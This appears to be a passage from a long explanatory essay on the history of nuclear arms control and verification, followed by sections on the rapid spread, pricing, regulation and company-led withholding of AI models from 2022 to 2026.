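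The forecast had the same weakness as the missile-gap estimates. Forecasters started from the number of countries that would be able to build a bomb, but most of those countries decided not to build one. The warning may also have helped prevent the spread it predicted, because it pushed governments to act.

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together. Each would have lost influence if its allies had acquired their own bombs, and Soviet leaders particularly wanted to keep West Germany from getting one. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970.

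The treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, all of which had tested one before 1967. They promised not to help anyone else acquire them. All other members promised not to acquire them, and in return received a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five also promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) accuses all five of neglecting that commitment.

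Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and admit its inspectors. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They check a plant's accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

missing material = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors measure only 540, the missing 10 kilograms exceed the IAEA's alarm threshold of 8, the amount it counts as enough for one bomb. Large plants are harder to check this way. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by that standard. Inspectors there have to depend more on cameras, seals and their constant presence.

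At first the inspectors mainly checked material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA has since asked members to accept wider access, but they can refuse.

The treaty's own effect on the number of nuclear states is hard to establish. Governments that did not want a bomb had little reason not to sign, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003, three years before its first test. American protection made a bomb less necessary for West Germany and Japan, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Still, inspections gave governments some assurance that their neighbours were not building a bomb, which removed one reason to build their own. The treaty would probably have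 achieved much less without alliances and threats.

### Why fifty surviving missiles can be enough

A surprise nuclear attack makes military sense only if it prevents retaliation. If a country has 1,000 missiles, a first strike that destroys 95 percent of them still leaves 50, enough to devastate the attacker's largest cities. Weapons that would survive an attack and could then retaliate are called a second-strike force. If both sides have one, neither gains by attacking first, and neither has to fire early for fear of losing its missiles on the ground.

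The superpowers protected some of their missiles in concrete silos and put others on submarines, which are very hard to find. The first American missile submarine went on patrol in 1960, and the Soviet Union had a comparable type by the late 1960s. Each country could then destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. This became known as mutual assured destruction, and some proposals for deterrence between AI powers borrow from it.

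The number of missiles still matters when arsenals are small. If a country has only 20 missiles, an attack that destroys 95 percent of them leaves one. Once an arsenal passes a certain size, especially if some of its missiles are on submarines at sea, additional missiles make much less difference. That made arms control easier, because a small violation was not an immediate danger. A rival would have to build many secret missiles, and also find the submarines, before it could hope to escape retaliation.

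In the 1960s engineers developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. If each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying a silo, a silo targeted by two has a 9 percent chance of surviving, so an attacker needs 2,000 warheads to destroy about 910 of 1,000 silos. That takes 2,000 missiles with one warhead each, but only 200 with ten each. An attacker with ten-warhead missiles therefore destroys several enemy missiles for each one it uses, which gives both sides a reason to fire first.

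Both governments were also developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors built to destroy incoming warheads. No interceptor system could have stopped 1,000 missiles, but one able to stop 50 might have been enough against those left after a first strike destroyed 95 percent of them. A defence could therefore make its owner more tempted to strike first, and the rival would have good reason to build more missiles in response.

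### Limits that satellites could check

After two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One of these, the ABM Treaty, limited each country to two defended areas, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors at each. By accepting these limits, both leaders deliberately left their own populations exposed to retaliation.

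The second agreement, SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep its 1,054 ICBM silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each had to scrap older launchers to reach its limit.

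The higher Soviet numbers made the agreement look unfair to many Americans. The American government answered, in briefing notes from that month transcribed in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), that it had no plans for more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year and might have gone on adding silos. The freeze therefore restrained the Soviet Union, which was still building. The United States was also ahead in bombers and MIRVs, which SALT I did not cover.

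Each government monitored the other through its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors, which had been the main obstacle in the test ban talks. A silo takes many months to dig and equip, and a missile submarine is over 100 metres long and comes from one of a few shipyards, so analysts could count both from photographs. According to the State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal what it was building. A joint commission met regularly to discuss suspicions.

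Satellites could not show everything. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research group, lists new Soviet silos among the alleged violations of SALT I. Soviet officials explained that the silos were underground launch control centres, and the American government eventually accepted this. The commission could settle the matter because the silos were visible.

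Satellites also could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators limited launchers. The text of SALT I, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, expressly permitted both sides to modernise their missiles. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each instead of one, which added 1,100 warheads without any new silos. The Soviet Union soon deployed its own MIRVs.

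The method worked for objects that were large, fairly few and slow to build. Some AI data centres fit that description, but a file of model weights does not.

Later negotiators tried to limit MIRVs. A 1974 framework, reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), allowed each side 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which only 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Because the warheads were hidden inside the missiles, the SALT II treaty of 1979 counted every missile of a given type as having MIRVs once a country had tested that type with them. The Senate never approved SALT II, because Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, but *SALT Treaties* reports that both countries observed its main limits until 1986 and largely did so afterwards. It also concludes that SALT helped to stabilise the military balance without greatly reducing it, which fits the record well.

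### More warheads, false alarms and new protests

Measured by the number of weapons, the race did not become more stable until the late 1980s. The American stockpile fell from a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 22,217 by late 1989, according to Defense Department figures quoted in *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. But the Soviet stockpile grew from about 5,000 in 1964 to 40,000 or more in 1986, an increase much larger than the American cuts.

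The National Academies found that the combined explosive power of American weapons, by contrast, fell steadily from the mid-1960s, and that the average weapon shrank from more than a megaton to little over 200 kilotons. But warheads were also becoming more accurate, and an accurate small warhead can be better at destroying a silo than an inaccurate large one, so the fall in explosive power did not make a first strike any harder.

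Secure second-strike forces did not prevent mistakes either. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live warning system. The following June, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with so few. Commanders who know that their submarines will survive can wait for better information, but they may still decide not to.

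The protest movement, which had shrunk after the 1963 test ban, returned on a larger scale. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe in response to new Soviet missiles aimed at the region. Some of the American missiles could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes, leaving little time to check whether an alarm was real. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982, many of them calling for a freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Millions demonstrated in Western Europe the following year. NATO still began deploying the missiles in November 1983.

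By then the rivalry had become more predictable, with agreed ceilings and regular talks, but it was no smaller and still prone to accidents.

### Destroying missiles and admitting inspectors

Real reductions began after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In December 1987, Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all of their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991.

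Many of these missiles travelled on trucks, which made them much harder to count from space than missiles in silos. A complete ban made violations easier to prove, because finding a single missile would be enough. Gorbachev also accepted the inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. American inspectors visited Soviet bases to watch the missiles being destroyed, and a permanent team monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk. A Soviet team monitored a plant in Utah in the same way.

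Western protest may help explain the American role in this agreement. Reagan first offered such a ban in 1981, when European demonstrations were growing and few officials expected the Soviet Union to accept. Protest explains less about why the Soviet Union accepted six years later, although Gorbachev listened to Western scientists and campaigners.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) was the first to require deep cuts in long-range weapons. One of its successors, New START, let inspectors choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it. The table lists the main American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties after 1963.

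| Treaty | Main limit on each side | How they checked it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two defended areas, later one | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Freeze on missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977, though both sides kept to it |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Satellites and monitoring of test flights | Never came into force |
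| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of a violation |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, counted as carrying 6,000 warheads | Satellites, inspectors and exchanges of data | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, counted as carrying 1,550 warheads | Satellites, inspectors and exchanges of data | Expired in February 2026 |

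New START counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, however many it could actately carry. Negotiators chose this rule, which inspectors could apply easily, over one that gave the true total. In its last declaration, in March 2023, the United States reported 1,419 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Kristensen and colleagues put the figure at 1,670 in 2026, because they include the bombs and missiles stored at bomber bases.

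The treaties were not the main cause of the fall in warheads. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, although officials often credit recent arms control agreements. Kristensen and Norris add that such agreements traditionally did not cover short-range or stored weapons, and did not require anyone to destroy a warhead. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons without any treaty or inspections. According to Woolf, the two governments decided that they could manage with fewer weapons as their relations improved, and then wrote the lower numbers into treaties. The treaties mainly made the cuts predictable and let each side verify that the other was complying.

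### Rival explanations

Mutual vulnerability is the most common explanation for the absence of nuclear war. It explains well why American and Soviet leaders were cautious in crises after 1962, but not why their arsenals were so large. A government that can destroy its rival even after suffering a first strike has no obvious need for 20,000 more warheads.

In their 2020 book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the superpowers kept racing because neither believed the stalemate was secure. Each tried to track the other's submarines and to build missiles accurate enough to destroy its silos. In a 2017 article in *International Security*, they calculated that the chance of one American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo had risen from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each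 of 1,000 silos, about 830 would survive at the earlier rate and 40 at the later one. They also argue that better sensors are making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find.

These figures show that silos have become much less safe, but not that a first strike would succeed. A leader would have to trust an untested plan to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at the same time, and a small error would kill millions of people. Lieber and Press are more persuasive about why the competition continued than about whether either side could have won a nuclear war.

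The shock of the Cuban crisis explains the timing of the hotline and probably some of the later caution. It cannot be the only reason for the arms limits, because the largest Soviet build-up came after the crisis.

Cost helps explain both the ABM Treaty and Gorbachev's reforms. Missile defences were expensive and unlikely to work, which made them easier to give up. The Soviet economy was stagnating by the 1980s, but earlier Soviet leaders had accepted the expense of the arms race for decades, so Gorbachev's belief that the country could be safe with fewer weapons must also have mattered.

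The superpowers' shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb best explains the NPT, though the treaty did nothing to reduce the two largest arsenals. Woolf also points to a norm that governments should reserve nuclear weapons for the most extreme circumstances, but this is hard to separate from fear of retaliation.

Luck must be part of the reason there has been no nuclear war, because on several occasions the outcome depended on one officer's judgement or on someone noticing a mistake in time. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since 1962, the chance of avoiding one for the 64 years to 2026 would have been about 53 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would have been only about 4 percent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but not against a risk of 1 percent a year, which would still be too high for most people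 to accept.

No single explanation covers the whole period. Both sides' vulnerability and their memory of the Cuban missile crisis best explain the caution of the 1960s and 1970s, while political change in Moscow better explains the cuts after 1987. The arms limits of the 1970s also depended on satellites, because without them neither side could have relied on the other's promises.

### Without New START

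New START expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in decades no treaty limited American and Russian long-range weapons. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for another year. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to keep to those limits for six months, but the deal came without agreed definitions or inspections. Both countries could add hundreds of warheads to missiles they already have. The US Navy had also reduced the launch tubes on each of its missile submarines from 24 to 20 under the treaty, and Lewis believes it can reverse the change fairly easily.

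Kristensen and colleagues estimate the world's arsenals at the start of 2026 as follows. The total column includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Usable warheads | Total | Trend in usable warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Possibly growing |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Shrinking slowly |
| China | 620 | 620 | Growing |
| France | 290 | 370 | Stable, but the president ordered an increase in March 2026 |
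| Britain | 225 | 225 | Growing, or about to |
| India | 190 | 190 | Growing |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Growing |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Growing |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 | Growing |

The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are taking apart old weapons. The number available for use has risen every year since 2017, when it was 9,272, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). About 2,100 warheads are on high alert, ready for use at short notice.

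China has the fastest-growing arsenal. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silo fields and could have at least as many ICBMs as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Even with 1,000 warheads, it would have only about a quarter as many as either country.

Agreeing on numbers of warheads is harder in a three-way rivalry. Suppose that each of three countries, with arsenals *x*, *y* and *z*, wants at least as many warheads as the other two combined. Then *x* ≥ *y* + *z* and *y* ≥ *x* + *z*. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2*z*, so *z* must be zero. The same reasoning applies to *x* and *y*, so all three countries can meet their aims only if none has any warheads. If each wants only a force that would survive an attack, however, all three can have one. The prospects for an agreement therefore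 depend largely on whether governments aim to match their rivals' combined arsenals or only to be able to retaliate.

The NPT is also under strain. Its members meet roughly every five years to review it, and on 22 May 2026 a four-week review conference in New York became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. An important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on the sentence and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear power station its troops occupied, and the United States had blocked it in 2015 over a conference on the Middle East.

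The conference's failure didn't change any member's legal obligations, and members from all sides still expressed support for the treaty. The dispute about Iran may do more lasting harm. Many governments wanted the conference to express concern that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, while others focused on the fact that two nuclear-armed states had bombed a non-nuclear NPT member. Either view could weaken confidence in the treaty's original bargain.

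On 19 November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, the first such meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They set no limits or timetable. Putin said the new declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises had endorsed the 1985 statement in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine.

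The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes a possible change in China's position. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition for negotiating, that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. But Trump told Fox News that same morning that China would stop building only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing." If all 2,000 came from the usable stockpile, the United States would still have about 1,700 warheads to China's 620.

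## AI as a mass-market product, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT as a free test version on 30 November 2022, without needing anyone's permission. Four years later, more than 1.2 billion people were using it every week, about one in seven people worldwide. By comparison, the United States had one full-scale nuclear power station four years after Congress first let American companies own reactors.

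### Who uses AI and who pays for it

OpenAI has announced the number of weekly ChatGPT users from time to time:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| July 2026 | 1 billion |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion |

A weekly user is anyone who uses ChatGPT at least once in seven days, so a student who asks one question counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day. Someone with two accounts may count twice. Google reported 750 million users of its Gemini app in early 2026, but that was a monthly count, which is always higher than a weekly count. The two figures also can't be added, because many people use both products.

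OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, but it reached that number later. Growth then picked up. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said on 2 November that ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

ChatGPT reached a billion users in three years and eight months, faster than any social network had. Facebook took six years according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and eight and a half according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The shorter figure fits a count from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, and the longer one fits a count from 2004, when it launched among students.

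About one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users paid for it in December 2026, when OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February OpenAI had reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users.

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary enormously. In 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey, the EU's statistics office Eurostat and the US Census Bureau all asked about it:

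| Survey | What it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Organisations that regularly use AI in at least one department or function | 88 percent |
| Eurostat | EU businesses with ten or more staff that use any AI technology | 20 percent |
| Census Bureau | American businesses that used AI for anything in the previous two weeks | About 18 percent |

McKinsey's respondents came largely from bigger organisations, and a company counted as using AI even if only one team, such as marketing, used it. The Census Bureau weights all firms equally, so a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank. On an older and narrower Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent two years later. None of these percentages measures how much of a company's work AI does.

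### Prices and revenue

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charged $25 per million tokens sent to its strongest model and $125 per million tokens the model wrote (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*). The next version cost $10 and $50 in June (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), and by November the price was $8 and $40 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A 1,000-word summary of a 50,000-word document would have cost about $1.83 in April and 59 cents in November, when the model was also better.

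ChatGPT's first paid plan cost $20 a month. If all 100 million paying users paid that much, revenue would be $24 billion a year, though OpenAI also sells cheaper plans and much more expensive ones. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company earns less than that over the year.

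Revenue helps to pay for the next model but does not cover its full cost. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for data centres. Revenue of $20 billion a year would pay about a ninth of that. Investors and lenders have to supply the rest, and they do so because they expect sales to keep growing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Free users therefore help a company raise money, as long as investors believe that enough of them will pay later.

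### Why a model spreads faster than a reactor

To use ChatGPT, customers needed little beyond the phone or computer and internet connection they already had. A utility that wants nuclear power has to build a reactor, which needs a site, cooling water and power lines. American regulators licensed Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, in February 2012, and it began commercial operation in July 2023. That wait of more than eleven years was over twice as long as ChatGPT took to gain most of its users.

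The cost of copying matters even more. If a developer spends *F* on creating a model and *c* on serving each user, then with *n* users

cost per user = *F* ÷ *n* + *c*

If *F* is $500 million, each user's share is $500 with a million users but only 42 cents with 1.2 billion. A reactor builder never gets this advantage, because a second reactor costs nearly as much as the first. But *c* is not close to zero, since every answer takes chips and electricity, which is why AI companies limit free use.

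A free version makes sense when the upfront cost is large and each extra user costs little. It lets people try the product before they pay. In early 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American users on the free version or the cheapest plan. General Electric had a similar idea when it sold the Oyster Creek reactor at a loss, but buyers of such plants waited years to find out how well they worked.

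Consumers need no licence to use either ChatGPT or electricity from a reactor, but the producers faced different rules. A utility needed two federal permits for a single plant at one site, whereas OpenAI needed none to release ChatGPT, and its website reached most of the world on the first day.

An AI company also starts earning money from a model as soon as it releases it. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November. Reactors took years to build, which gave regulators time to act, but a government may still be studying one AI model when the next goes on sale.

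The contrast is weaker for the data centres that AI companies now depend on. These need land, building permits and huge amounts of electricity, and they take years to plan and connect.

### Does use lag behind capability?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Early users try these products, and people and institutions change how they work only after that. A law firm, for instance, has to choose a research tool, train its staff, decide who checks the output and perhaps stop billing by the hour.

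Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s but got little benefit for about forty years, until they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors instead of one central shaft. Civilian nuclear power fits the pattern too. Physicists achieved a controlled chain reaction in 1942, but reactors still supplied only a fifth of American electricity in 2000.

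A billion users in under four years looks like strong evidence against this, but Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that using an app is different from reorganising a business around it. They cite an estimate that generative AI assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of American working hours in 2024, when tens of millions of Americans were already using it. The figures for 2026 partly support them. In February only about 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying business users. In June Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) carried an announcement that the Indian technology company TCS would give Claude to 50,000 employees. That is a big contract, but TCS sells technology and employs more than half a million people.

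Other 2026 figures suggest that use is deepening faster than the electricity example implies. OpenAI had about 59 million paying individual and business users in February and more than 100 million paying users in December. Factory owners also had to buy motors and knock down walls to use electricity, while an office worker can change how they write reports in an afternoon.

Four years of data cannot settle a claim about decades. The claim may also become impossible to disprove if its defenders can call any amount of use shallow. The share of working hours spent using AI and the output per worker would be a fairer test. On those measures, the claim still looks reasonable for the economy as a whole, but weaker for software, where programmers have changed their methods within two or three years.

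The thesis is also about typical users, and some dangers do not depend on them. Nuclear power spread slowly, but the bomb changed relations between governments within a few years, when only one or two of them had it. Restating their case in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, but a deployment can be as small as one skilled attacker using AI.

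### What the law requires before a release

Ordinary law applied to ChatGPT from the start. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to keep it out of the country for about four weeks. The EU, China and the United States have since taken different approaches to new models.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document how they built a model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model could do harm on a large scale. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model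 off the market. Developers do not need approval before releasing a model.

The EU has postponed duties that apply to particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, its maker must show that it meets set standards, usually through the maker's own assessment. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but will now start in December 2027 for most of these uses and in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay hardly affects the release of a chatbot, but it leaves people with less protection when an employer or a bank relies on AI to make decisions about them.

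China comes closest to requiring a licence. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under an official technical standard, companies should test the chatbot with at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. Unacceptable answers include discrimination, leaks of personal data and challenges to the political system. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025. The rules do not cover models that a company keeps in-house or offers only abroad, so they restrict what Chinese users can read much more than what Chinese laboratories can build.

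The United States has no federal licence for AI models. President Joe Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report their largest training runs and their safety tests, but Trump cancelled that order in January 2025. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and that a draft federal law would temporarily override some state AI laws. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious incidents.

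On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary federal review of AI models. A developer can give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, runs classified tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump had refused to sign the draft in May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The final order does not require licences or clearance before release, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

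By late June, OpenAI and Google were among the companies already submitting models, and the White House was pressing Meta to join, according to Hale's *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026). Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but did not disclose its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration forced a model off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using it or its sister model, Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

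According to Anthropic, the government had heard of a "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards, but offered only verbal evidence of it. The company said the technique had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a product to defend, but it is hard for outsiders to judge a model's withdrawal when the government keeps its reasons secret. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with officials on future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the right to reimpose them. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. On the day the controls ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

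The directive worked quickly because Anthropic held the weights, and it would have done little about an open-weight model.

"Mostly unregulated" fairly describes how ChatGPT spread in the United States and Europe up to the summer of 2025. By December 2026 it no longer fits the EU or China, and it only partly fits the United States. "Mostly unlicensed" would be more accurate, because outside China a company can release a model to the public without prior approval, though it may have to publish information about the model, and the authorities can sometimes withdraw it afterwards. Early nuclear regulation was nearly the reverse, controlling entry strictly and safety more loosely. The Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s and the American government in June 2026 both lacked a clear public standard for what was safe enough.

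### Models and methods held back

Companies have also restricted their own products. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, generally available. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. Every major operating system and web browser had some of them (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anyone with the model could have used it to find ways into other people's computers.

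Anthropic instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use to help them find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, but Willison, an independent programmer, thought the restriction was justified.

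The restriction lasted nine weeks. Anthropic then publicly released Fable 5, a later model of the same class, with safeguards that redirected some questions, such as those about hacking, to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly the company had moved from thinking no safeguards were good enough to a public release. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, remained available only to vetted users. By November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to its successor.

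This resembles a licence for the user, except that a company issues it. Governments mean to keep controls on fissile material for good, whereas Anthropic was trying to give defenders a few months' head start because it assumed other developers would soon have equally capable models.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the American government, limited access to the findings and decided not to publish the methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged an immediate move to those standards. Both companies now plan to finish adopting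 them in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

Withholding a method cannot hide that it exists. Soviet designers gained from knowing after August 1945 that an atomic bomb would work, and other laboratories now know that these weaknesses can be found. Two companies found them independently, which suggests that a third could. But complete silence would have left everyone else with no reason to hurry. The companies also quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

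Here secrecy has to last only until people replace the old cryptography, whereas nothing comparable can make a bomb design useless. Even after the replacement, messages already intercepted and stored may remain at risk.

The discovery poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because models that no customer had used led the government to change its advice to the whole country. They could reply that nobody has yet been harmed, and that replacing the world's encryption will be the kind of slow institutional work they describe.

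## The AI race between companies and between states, 2017 to 2026

People use "the AI race" for two competitions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies compete for customers, researchers and capital. The United States and China compete for economic and military power. The two overlap because the American government depends on those companies' models and the companies cite China when they lobby. But slowing one would not necessarily slow the other. For example, a treaty between the United States and China would not stop OpenAI from trying to win Anthropic's customers.

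### A close race between companies

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Google model had been since February. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, remarks that these companies were calling for a slowdown in advanced AI while releasing one new model after another.

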